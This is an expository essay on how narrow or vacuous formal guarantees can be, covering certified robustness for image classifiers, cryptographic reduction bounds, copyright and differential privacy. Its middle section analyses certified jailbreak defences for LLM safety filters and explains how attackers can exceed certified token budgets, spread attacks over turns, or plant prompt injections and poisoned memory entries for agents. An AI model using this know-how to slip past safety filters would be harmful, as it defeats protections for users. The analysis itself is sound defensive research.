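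The smoothing that produces the certificates reduces clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifier in the 2025 tests labels 88.6% of pictures correctly without smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Smoothing lowers this to 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1. At σ = 1, a deployer therefore loses correct labels for about a third of all pictures, and the certificates reach a radius of 2 for only 24% of pictures.

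Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level σ for each image, instead of using one σ for all images. The certificate remains valid as long as the chosen σ is constant throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error allowances add up. On ImageNet, they certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at a radius of 2, with 74.0% clean accuracy. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies slightly more images at a radius of 0.5 and none at a radius of 2.

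LipNeXt mislabels more than half of ImageNet images even without an attack, and at a radius of 1 it certifies far fewer than smoothing does. However, it runs only once per image, and its certificates are deterministic.

Some much higher figures require caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports at least 76% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3 in the ℓ1 measure, which is the sum of the sizes of all changes. The best earlier result it lists is 29.2%. Its method replaces most of the sampling with calculations on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. Such a result certifies the real network only if the proof also limits the error from this simplification.

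### Why smoothing is weak in high dimensions

Many attackers change every value in an image slightly, and ℓ∞ describes such changes better than ℓ2. In an image with d values, changing each value by at most t can produce an ℓ2 change as large as t√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. This simple conversion has achieved state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

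To certify an ℓ∞ change, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius √d times as large, where d is the number of values in the image. For a change of 8 grey levels on a 224 × 224 RGB image, that radius is about 12.2. If the certified radius is capped at 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, so the noise on each value would have a standard deviation over three times the difference between black and white. It is hard to see how any classifier could recognise the picture.

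On CIFAR-10, the same 8 levels require a radius of 1.74. The highest certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues report at a radius of 1.75 is 8.8%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10%, because the test set is split evenly among ten classes.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might yield natural guarantees for other measures of change. Two papers from 2020 proved that other noise offers little gain for ℓ∞. Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise added independently to each value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d or faster, which is no better than Gaussian noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that noise of any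 kind must grow in proportion to √d on almost every pixel to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier.

These results are less discouraging for higher-resolution versions of the same image. If a classifier averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, much of the added noise cancels out. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with this averaging, doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a 32 × 32 image thus corresponds to 3.5 on a 224 × 224 image, where ImageNet classifiers certify few images.

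The limits also apply only to proofs based solely on the votes. A proof that uses the network's internal structure, as the Lipschitz method does, could in principle exceed them.

### Why larger radii are not always better

Regulators or customers could demand larger certified radii, but beyond some size a classifier cannot meet the demand without making mistakes. Suppose two images show different things and lie a distance D apart. If a classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii cannot both exceed D/2, because the image halfway between them would then need two different labels.

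In the ℓ∞ norm, every image lies within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey image, because pixel values range from 0 to 1. Any image with a certified radius above 0.5 must therefore get the same label as the grey image. With ten equally common classes, certified accuracy beyond this radius cannot exceed 10%, whatever method the developer uses.

Problems can start much earlier. In a photograph of a small bird in the sky, the bird might fill 20 × 20 pixels, with each of its values differing from the sky by half the full range. Painting the bird out would then be a change of length 17, so a classifier with a certified radius of 18 would have to keep labelling the image "bird" when only sky was left. The 10-level brightness shift, which leaves the bird where it was, has a length of 15. The ℓ2 measure hardly distinguishes the two changes, so no single radius can cover a good range of harmless changes while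 excluding all the meaningful ones.

In 2020 Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that some certified radii were already too large. They altered handwritten digits within a classifier's certified radius and asked people to label the results. Some of the altered digits looked like different numbers to people, but the classifier provably kept its original answer. Certified accuracy counts these cases as successes because it assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere within the radius.

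This objection is strong for simple images. On a digit of 28 × 28 pixels, erasing a stroke of nine white pixels is a change of length only 3, and it could turn a 7 into a 1. The objection is much weaker for the radii of 0.5 to 2 that researchers use for ImageNet, where a change of length 2 can turn only one black pixel white.

### The case for small radii

Defenders of certification can reply that a small radius is still the answer to a precise question. Massena and colleagues distinguish two questions: how badly a system can perform against an attacker with a given budget, and how large a budget the attacker needs to push performance below a chosen level. Testing against known attacks cannot settle either, because someone may invent a better attack. A certificate settles the first for a budget equal to its radius, and gives a minimum budget for the second.

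The smallest changes are also the ones that first made adversarial examples alarming, because people cannot see them. Cohen and colleagues found that their smoothed classifiers had much higher certified accuracy than an undefended network had when they attacked it. A company that screens uploaded pictures might use certificates to rule out invisible edits that change a picture's classification, and send pictures with no certificate to a human reviewer.

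The Lipschitz method's speed is an advantage for such uses. Massena and colleagues used it to compute certificates for 1,024 × 1,024 street scenes in less than a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than smoothing.

The case is weaker when developers offer the same radii as protection against physical events. Park and colleagues motivate their work with changes in viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise that could endanger self-driving cars. On a 224 × 224 image, a sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range produces a change with a Euclidean length of 8.7, seventeen times a radius of 0.5. A certificate with that radius is practically vacuous against stickers and changes in lighting, however many test images have one.

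## Certificates for prompts to language models

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request will sometimes comply if the user adds or changes a few words, a technique called jailbreaking. One defence is a safety filter, a classifier that blocks harmful prompts before they reach the chatbot. A certificate for a filter proves that small changes to a harmful prompt cannot make the filter miss it.

Researchers usually measure changes to text by counting tokens. A substitution certificate with radius k covers every version of a prompt in which an attacker has replaced up to k tokens. A suffix certificate of length k covers every version with up to k tokens added at the end. Neither covers a complete rewording of the prompt.

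These certificates cover only the detection of harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have a perfect certificate. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms separately.

### Checking shortened prompts

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. To certify suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful.

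The certified accuracy is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, whatever k is. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, recognised 92% of them. A small classifier trained for the task recognised all 120 requests kept for testing. A deployer could advertise the same percentages with k = 20 or k = 1,000.

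A larger k takes more computing time and risks more false alarms, because each extra check is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. If a programmer asks, "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", removing the last four tokens leaves a question that any filter should flag, so erase-and-check would block the prompt. With k = 20, the method still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier, but these were simple questions that ChatGPT had written.

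If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the method needs far more checks, because it must try every way of removing up to k tokens. At k = 6, a 20-token prompt needs about 60,000 checks and a 1,000-token prompt about 10¹⁵. With the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt at k = 6, on prompts that averaged 14 tokens. They knew of no attack that scatters tokens like this.

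Checking only a random sample of the shortened prompts takes less computation but provides no guarantee. With a 30% sample, this method caught more than 90% of attacks that used 20-token suffixes, all of which the small classifier missed on its own.

### Voting on altered prompts

Randomized smoothing, the voting method used for images, also works on text if random changes to the words replace the Gaussian noise. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the chatbot on each and follows the majority. If each of ten copies independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, the probability that at least half of them defeat it is 99.4%. If each copy's chance is 40%, that probability falls to 37%.

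The certificate therefore depends on how often altering a copy of the prompt makes the attack fail. *SmoothLLM* assumes that an attack fails once enough of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, object that this rarely holds in practice. They allow the attack to survive such changes with some probability and estimate the defence's success from data on real attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on new attacks behaving like those already measured.

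### Certified radii on AdvBench

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified individual prompts without such an assumption. They instructed language models to act as filters and tested them on 50 AdvBench requests. For each request, their program made a million copies and masked each token in each copy with probability β = 10%. A second model filled in the masked tokens, and the filter then judged each copy. The system treated a prompt as harmful if the share of flagged copies reached a threshold τ.

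Suppose an attacker replaces k tokens. A masked copy of the new prompt can match a masked copy of the original only if the mask hides all k of those tokens, which happens with probability $\beta^k$. The proof assumes the worst about all other copies, namely that the filter flags none of them. If the filter flags a share p of the original's copies, it must therefore still flag at least

$$p-(1-\beta^k)$$

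of the new prompt's copies. Even with p = 100%, this is only 10% after one replacement, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A majority vote could not certify a single token.

Chen and colleagues instead set τ at 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. At this threshold, certifying one token requires p to be just over 90%, two tokens just over 99%, and four tokens about 99.995%.

The average certified radius was 1.64 tokens across three filters, and 1.63 when the program replaced tokens at random instead of masking them. For individual filters, the averages ranged from 1.00 with Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 2.02 with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also recalculated the averages for other thresholds and for fewer copies:

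| Threshold τ | Copies per prompt | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1,000,000 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.000046 | 100,000 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.000046 | 10,000 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

Using fewer copies shrinks the radius because p is a lower confidence limit. Even if the filter flags all of 10,000 copies, p is only 99.95%, too low to certify four tokens. The steps in the masking column imply that about a quarter of the certificates covered four tokens and most of the others covered only one.

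### What the low threshold costs

A low threshold enlarges the certificate because the system still blocks a harmful prompt if the filter flags only a small fraction of its altered copies after an attack. But the same threshold applies to ordinary requests. If the filter judged 99.99% of the altered copies of a harmless question correctly, it would still flag one in 10,000, which would be enough for the system to block the question.

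To reduce false alarms, Chen and colleagues told their filters to answer "safe" whenever a request was unclear, which may make them miss vaguely worded harmful requests. They chose τ using ordinary questions from MT-Bench, a test set for chatbots, and 100,000 altered copies of each question. If the filter flags none of the copies of a question, one can be 99% confident that it would flag a share below 0.000046 of all such copies. They acknowledge that this does not establish the false alarm rate for other requests, since they had no separate questions to check the threshold on.

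A running service would also struggle to detect such a small share. If an attack lowered the share of flagged copies to the threshold, a service that tested 100 copies would have only a 0.5% chance of finding a flagged one. It would have to test about 15,000 copies for a 50% chance. For a service that can test only 100 copies, the certificate is therefore practically vacuous near the edge of the radius. Chen and colleagues needed about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics cards to compute the full set of certificates.

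Erase-and-check has an even lower threshold, since one flagged version is enough to flag the prompt, but it avoids the sampling problem by checking every version. Kumar and colleagues showed that if the method required a majority of versions to be flagged, it could not certify suffixes longer than half the maximum number of erased tokens.

Attack tests suggest that random alteration protects against more than two changed tokens, though they don't show how many more. Chen and colleagues attacked chatbots with 20-token suffixes and full knowledge of the defences. Chatbots with non-random defences refused at most 2% of the harmful requests, while those with randomised defences refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues consider the higher figures too optimistic, because randomness makes a successful suffix harder to find but doesn't rule one out.

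Random masking and random replacement are particularly weak against long attacks in ordinary language. Against one such attack, Vicuna-7B refused 66% of requests with no defence, but only 30% with masking and 16% with replacement.

### When a longer certificate is wrong

A few words can change what a request means. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb and then adds, "Do not answer this." With those four extra tokens, the prompt may reasonably count as harmless, but a filter with a suffix certificate of four tokens or more would still have to block it.

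Their suffix experiment shows that a certificate can grow without the filter improving. They left the first ten tokens of each prompt unchanged, added padding at the end and randomly masked tokens after the tenth. With Llama-3-8B as the filter, the average radius was 6.57 replaced tokens at a masking rate of 25% and 12.35 at 50%. At 100% it was infinite, because the filter received none of the original tokens after the tenth. These radii apply to replacements within the masked region, so they do not certify suffixes of arbitrary length.

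Substitution certificates have a similar limit. For each of the 50 requests, Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens whose removal would make the request harmless. A filter that classifies requests correctly by meaning must change its answer once those tokens are removed, so its radius must be smaller than that number. They estimated that the largest sensible radius averaged 2.12 tokens, slightly above the 2.02 they certified with GPT-4o.

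This is a good defence of the small radii on AdvBench, where many requests depend on two or three words, but it relies on the researchers' own annotations, which nobody else repeated. When they used GPT-4o to fill the gaps for the Llama-3-8B filter, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the estimated limit. GPT-4o could fill in harmful words from the context, so the filter could flag a prompt even after an attacker had removed them. The certificate can then guarantee a wrong answer, as with the altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

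### Certified lengths and real text

AdvBench requests average 16 tokens and none exceeds 33, so 1.6 tokens is about a tenth of a typical request. People often send chatbots much longer text, and in a 1,000-token document, 1.6 tokens would be less than 0.2%.

The masking certificate also has a limit that does not depend on the length of the prompt. With a masking rate of 10% and τ = 0.000046, the limit is four tokens. When Chen and colleagues lengthened their prompts by repeating each request up to five times, the average radius levelled off at about 3.9, while their estimate of the largest sensible radius rose to 14.6. Raising the masking rate to 25% raises the limit to seven tokens. Certifying 20 tokens would require masking at least 61% of the text, and certifying 100 would require about 91%.

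Someone attacking a chatbot has no need to hide the words they add to a prompt, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The best argument for small radii on images, that people cannot see the changes, therefore does not apply to prompts. The automatically generated suffixes that motivated much of this research were about 20 tokens long, but an attacker who knows that a certificate covers at most 20 added tokens can add 21.

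Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to make heavy deletion workable. Their method keeps the fixed instructions in a prompt, shows the model random subsets of the rest, and trains the model to work with the missing text. In tests against one class of known automated attacks on Llama-3, it reduced the success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The certified length still depends on how much text the method deletes. If a system kept 10 of 100 tokens and decided by majority, it could certify at most six replacements.

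Token counts are even less suitable when an AI agent reads web pages or emails, where an attacker can plant instructions (prompt injection). If the attacker wrote the whole page, there is no clean version from which to count changes. An attacker may also want the filter to raise a false alarm, because blocking a page could stop the agent from finishing its task. Kumar and colleagues did not certify against such false alarms because users have little reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful.

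*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes existing certified defences as limited and seeks guarantees that cover changes to text and images together. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses multi-turn conversations, in which an attacker can spread an attack over many messages.

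*SMSR* (2026) provides a certificate for agents that store notes from past interactions and retrieve the most relevant ones later. The certificate holds if an attacker controls no more than a set number of the stored entries under consideration, regardless of their length. Counting entries suits the threat better than counting tokens, but the deployer has to know how many entries an attacker could plant. In the system *SMSR* describes, the agent writes an entry after each interaction, so an attacker who interacts with it repeatedly could exceed the certified number.

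## Bounds that are empty at the size in use, in cryptography and copyright

Some guarantees in cryptography and copyright rule out nothing at the sizes people use. This makes them strictly vacuous, unlike a certificate that covers two tokens, which is weak but still rules out some attacks. Readers can't tell this from the wording of the theorems and have to calculate the bounds at those sizes.

### How the Blum-Blum-Shub proof works

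Computers make secret keys from random-looking bits, and an attacker who can predict the bits can work out the keys. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator, published in 1986, stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of bits. It uses a modulus N, the product of two large secret primes. Starting from the seed, it repeatedly squares the current number, keeps the remainder after division by N, and outputs the last j binary digits of that remainder. With N = 7 × 11 = 77, a seed of 3 and j = 1, the first four remainders are 9, 4, 16 and 25, and the output is 1, 0, 0, 1. A real modulus is hundreds or thousands of bits long.

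The security proof is a reduction. It shows how to turn any successful attack on the generator into a method of factoring N, so if factoring N is infeasible, the attack is too.

Suppose an attacker can tell M bits of output from M coin flips with advantage a, meaning that the attacker's probability of saying "generated" is higher by a for real output than for coin flips. If we replace the output bits with coin flips one at a time, at least one replacement must lower that probability by a/M or more. The attacker can therefore guess one bit from others slightly more often than half the time.

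The recipe then collects many such guesses on related numbers and takes majority votes, which eventually reveal square roots modulo N. Detecting a margin of d takes about 1/d² guesses, as in an opinion poll. The square roots reveal the factors of N. In the small example, 3 and 25 both have the square 9 modulo 77, and their difference, 22, shares the factor 11 with 77.

The loss factor of a reduction is the factoring time divided by the attack time. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if this factor is small, and this one is far from tight. For ten million bits and an advantage of 0.01, the margin a/M is 10⁻⁹, so the majority votes alone multiply the attacker's running time by about 10¹⁸.

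Sidorenko and Schoenmakers (2005), in *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator*, worked out the full cost for any j. If L(n) is the number of processor cycles needed to factor an n-bit modulus, they proved that no attack with advantage a can succeed within T cycles as long as

$$T\le\frac{L(n)}{36\,n\,(\log_2 n)\,D^2}-2^{2j+9}\,n\,D^4,\qquad D=\frac{(2^j-1)M}{a}.$$

The first term is the factoring time divided by the loss factor. The second subtracts the work the recipe does besides running the attack.

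### Inserting the recommended sizes

Earlier proofs were asymptotic. They showed that the generator stays secure as the modulus N grows without limit if j, the number of bits output per step, grows in proportion to log log N, but they did not fix the constant or cover any particular N. Practical advice assumed a constant of 1, which gives 9.6 for a 768-bit modulus, and so allowed nine bits per step.

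Koblitz and Menezes (2006), in *Another Look at "Provable Security" II*, inserted these values into the theorem, with M = 10⁷ and a = 0.01. Factoring a 768-bit modulus N takes about 2⁶⁸ cycles by the estimate that Sidorenko and Schoenmakers use. The first term is then about 2⁻²⁸ and the second about 2¹⁹², so the theorem's lower bound on an attack's running time is about −2¹⁹² cycles, which excludes no attack. A successful attack would yield a method of factoring N in about 2²⁸⁸ cycles. Known methods already take only about 2⁶⁸, so the attack would not contradict the assumed difficulty of factoring.

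Other proofs and a larger modulus do no better. The table applies three theorems to the same M and a.

| Theorem | Bits per step | Limit on T, 768-bit modulus | Limit on T, 2,048-bit modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexi and colleagues, 1988 | 9 | 2⁻²⁶³ | 2⁻²²⁷ |
| Sidorenko and Schoenmakers, 2005 | 9 | −2¹⁹² | −2¹⁹⁴ |
| Fischlin and Schnorr, 2000 | 1 | −2⁸² | −2⁸³ |

The positive limits in the first row also rule out no attacks, because every attack takes at least one cycle. With nine bits per step, Sidorenko and Schoenmakers' limit stays negative until the modulus is about 21,000 bits long.

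### What the proof is still good for

An empty bound does not show that this generator is insecure, and nobody has published a way to predict it that is faster than factoring its modulus. The reduction also rules out any flaw that would make the design easy to break at every size while factoring stays hard. A generator with no proof lacks that assurance. This is a good reason to prefer the design, but it does not justify calling a 768-bit version provably secure.

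Better mathematics is unlikely to close the gap. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers cite a result of Fischlin and Schnorr that finding the square root for an n-bit modulus takes at least about 0.17n/d² guesses when the margin is d. For a 768-bit modulus and a margin of 10⁻⁹, that is about 2⁶⁷ guesses. Since factoring the modulus takes 2⁶⁸ cycles, even the best possible version of this step would exclude only attacks that take a cycle or two.

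The remedy is to state security for concrete sizes and use the theorem to choose them. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers start from the user's requirement, for example about a million bits that no attacker can distinguish from coin flips with an advantage of 1/2 in 2¹⁰⁰ cycles. They then look for the modulus and the number of bits per step, j, that need the least computation per bit. They arrive at a 6,800-bit modulus with five bits per step, which they call quite slow. This answer needs checking, because their inequality, as printed, gives a limit of about −2¹³⁶ for those values, and reaching the target would take a modulus of roughly 9,200 bits.

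Deployers may ignore loss factors because accounting for them makes a system less efficient. *Memory-Tight Reductions* (2017) explains that a reduction that is not tight forces designers to enlarge the underlying problem. In *Another Look at Tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complain that leading researchers often fail to take the problem of non-tightness seriously, even for protocols of practical importance. Their examples include HMAC, a widely used message authentication method, and lattice-based cryptography. Software documentation can also omit the sizes. A numerical library's manual page, *Blum-Blum-Shub Generator*, describes the generator as cryptologically secure under a standard assumption but sets no minimum size for the primes and no upper limit on the bits per step.

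A similar choice is now being made for BBS signatures, an unrelated scheme named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham that lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing their identity. According to a research announcement from the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), a less efficient variant has a tight proof. Standards bodies and companies nevertheless moved to the more efficient version after researchers published a non-tight proof for it.

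### Near access-freeness

Generative models pose a different problem, because a model may reproduce a protected work from its training data without its user knowing. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee against this, near access-freeness. It compares the model with a safe model, which had no access to the work during training. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let safe_C(y|x) be the same probability for a model that never saw the work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, prompt x and output y,

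$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

Summing over all the outputs that resemble C gives the same limit on the chance of producing any of them. The factor 2^k plays the same role as $e^{\varepsilon}$ in differential privacy, but the condition restricts only the outputs, so a model could store its entire training set and still satisfy it.

The definition follows American copyright law, under which a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. A safe model's output can resemble the work only by coincidence, which should be extremely unlikely for a long work.

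Suppose a safe model would produce a certain passage with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. If k = 30, the real model produces it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If k = 60, the limit is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. For a longer passage with a safe probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, k = 60 gives a limit of 2⁻⁴⁴⁰. As with the generator's key size, k alone does not determine whether the bound excludes anything.

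The safe probability also depends on the prompt. If a user pastes a protected poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, even the safe model will produce one, so the bound is vacuous. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor isn't to blame for what people paste into it.

### Where k comes from and how it grows

Developers can obtain the guarantee by splitting the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one half, and training a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the smaller probabilities add up to Z before rescaling, then k is at most log₂(1/Z). Suppose each model copies a work from its own half 50% of the time and the two behave identically otherwise. Each work has almost zero probability under the model that wasn't trained on it,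 so the combined model hardly ever copies, and k = 1.

Vyas and colleagues tested this on language models, one token at a time. The average k was 0.508 bits per token for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 for models with 350 million, and the combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their k values add. At 0.228 bits per token, 1,000 tokens give k = 228, and the factor 2^k is about 10⁶⁹.

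A bound with a large k can still be meaningful, because the safe probability also shrinks with length. The larger models' uncertainty averaged 3.2 bits per token, so a typical 1,000-token passage would have a safe probability of around 2⁻³²⁰⁰, which would remain negligible even if multiplied by 2²²⁸. Vyas and colleagues offer this as a crude interpretation that assumes both quantities stay near their averages.

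Memorised passages violate that assumption. Suppose one model has memorised a passage and gives its next word a probability of 99%, while the other, safe model gives that word 10%. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 10% for this word and adds up to at most 1% across all other words. After rescaling, the combined model gives the memorised word a probability of at least 91%. It would reproduce 20 such words in a row about 15% of the time or more, while the safe model would do so with probability 10⁻²⁰. The theorem still holds, because k is about 3.2 at each of these words, fourteen times the average. The guarantee can therefore be too weak for the memorised passages it is meant to protect, even when the average k is low.

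### The image experiment

For images, Vyas and colleagues used a different method, in which the developer chooses a threshold k. The software generates an image with a model trained on all the data and discards it if its probability under that model is more than 2^k times its probability under either safe model. They added enough copies of two test pictures to CIFAR-10 to make up about 2% of the data, and set k to 500. The software discarded 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either picture.

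The resulting guarantee had k just under 501. Vyas and colleagues concede that this may look pessimistic but argue that it may not be vacuous. They use published estimates of how predictable such pictures are to put the safe probability of one exact picture at about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the guarantee limits the model's probability of generating that picture to less than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. They also note that their k covers every step the model takes to turn noise into a picture, so the value for the finished picture alone could be lower.

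This argument works for exact copies, as they acknowledge, but infringement requires only substantial similarity. A safe model is far more likely to produce one of the many pictures that resemble a work than the work itself. The bound is vacuous if that chance is above 2⁻⁵⁰¹, or about 10⁻¹⁵¹, which it could easily be for a simple drawing of a common object. The filter's success is therefore better evidence of protection than its value of k.

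### Copying that the guarantee allows

Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still copy verbatim. One of his constructions uses a training method that files each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user enters the description, the model trained on that work returns it with certainty. For every other output, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is then zero, so after rescaling the combined model also returns the work with certainty. In Cohen's example, a user describes the theme of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and the model returns the book. The method guarantees a separate k for each prompt, and for this prompt k is too large to provide meaningful protection.

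A fixed k for every prompt does not solve the problem, because users can ask more than once. If a user requests the passage from the earlier example in two halves, each half might have a safe probability of 2⁻²⁵. With k = 30, the upper limit on the probability of generating each half is 2⁵, or 32. Every probability is below that limit, so the guarantee is empty for each half, although it limited the chance of generating the whole passage in one request to one in a million.

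Cohen shows that a user can recover the entire training set even when k is tiny. In his construction, the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip, and the real model biases the flip according to one stored bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the two outcomes can have probabilities of 53.6% and 46.4%. A user who repeats one prompt about 1,000 times learns the bit with 99% confidence and can then move on to the next bit.

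Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that the method may still provide useful protection in many natural settings. But he also discusses an attack on real image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who prompted a protected model with a picture's original caption and got an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%, or 77.36% when combined with specially written prompts. They tested a modified filter that always kept a set share of the images, so the original theorem does not directly apply to their results, but Cohen still regards the results as strong evidence of a weakness.

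### Legal objections and an alternative

Lawyers have criticised the guarantee on other grounds. According to Cohen, the sharpest objection comes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who say that being able to copy the same thing from somewhere else is no defence. Cohen agrees that the comparison with a safe model would fail as a defence in court, because the real model had access to the work. Any protection has to come from making similar outputs rare, which again depends on the size of the bound. Vyas and colleagues left open whether courts would accept their approach.

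Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that such guarantees are too strict because they can restrict lawful uses, such as fair use. They also find them too lenient, because the guarantees fail if other items in the training data quote or imitate the protected work, since the "safe" model was then trained on parts of it. Cohen replies that nobody proposed to replace copyright law with a formula, and that a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement can be useful even if it is too strict, though he accepts that excessive leniency would be fatal.

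His alternative protects users who would be unlikely to copy if they worked with a model that had never seen the work. Let β be the largest chance that such a user would copy in that situation. Suppose the developer trains with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with one work as the privacy unit, and no protected expression appears in more than one training item. If the data give access to N protected works, the user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most

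$$(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\beta+N\delta .$$

Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. For ε = 5 and 200,000 works, and ignoring δ, a β of 10⁻⁶ limits the risk to about 30, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1, while 10⁻⁹ limits it to 3%. In Cohen's example, with the same ε and number of works, someone writing a wedding toast accepts a 10% risk, which he says requires a β of about 10⁻⁶. His formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the published figure fits only if one omits the factor $e^{5}$. He considers the approach most practical for datasets of tens of thousands of items, which would suit fine-tuning but not training a large model from scratch.

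## Guarantees that permit a stated share of failures

Cohen's limit on copying contains the term Nδ, which grows with the number of protected works. A δ that looks negligible for one work or one person can permit many failures across a large population. Other guarantees allow failures more explicitly, for example by promising a correct result in at least 90% of cases. Such a guarantee does not specify who falls into the other 10% or how badly the system fails them.

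### What δ permits across a population

Suppose an agency publishes the full record of each person in its database independently with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing about that person. Changing one person's record affects the output only if that record is published, so it changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ. The procedure therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest possible value. With 100 million people and δ = 10⁻⁵, it publishes about 1,000 complete records.

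*Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on the economics of choosing ε, gives the example of a program that publishes one randomly chosen record out of N. The program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, although it exposes somebody every time it runs. The paper therefore requires δ to be far below 1/N. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a consensus that δ should be below 1/N, and *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) says that it is often much smaller in practice. Theorists can be far stricter, as in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015), which sets δ at $1/n^{\log n}$ for n people. With natural logarithms, that is about 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for 100 million people.

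Multiplying δ by the number of protected units gives the number of full disclosures that a guarantee would permit on average. Three of the releases described earlier compare with the lottery as follows:

| Guarantee | Protected units | δ | Permitted disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 100 million people | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| ImageNet classifier with ε = 8 | 1.28 million photographs | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
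| VaultGemma | 12.7 billion sequences | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 |
| 2020 census, persons file | 331 million people | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |

The classifier and VaultGemma both use a δ of about one over the number of units, but the recommended δ is far below that.

Defenders of such values can reply that common ways of adding noise do not fail like the lottery. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014) informally explains δ as the probability that changing one record alters an output's probability by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. With Gaussian noise, the factor can exceed this limit, but usually only slightly. If one treats the census noise as Gaussian with ρ = 2.56, the privacy loss exceeds 17.14 about six times in 100 billion. The average excess in those cases is about 0.33, so an attacker's odds can grow by about 1.4 times the stated maximum. No record appears in full, because every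 output possible with a person's record is also possible without it.

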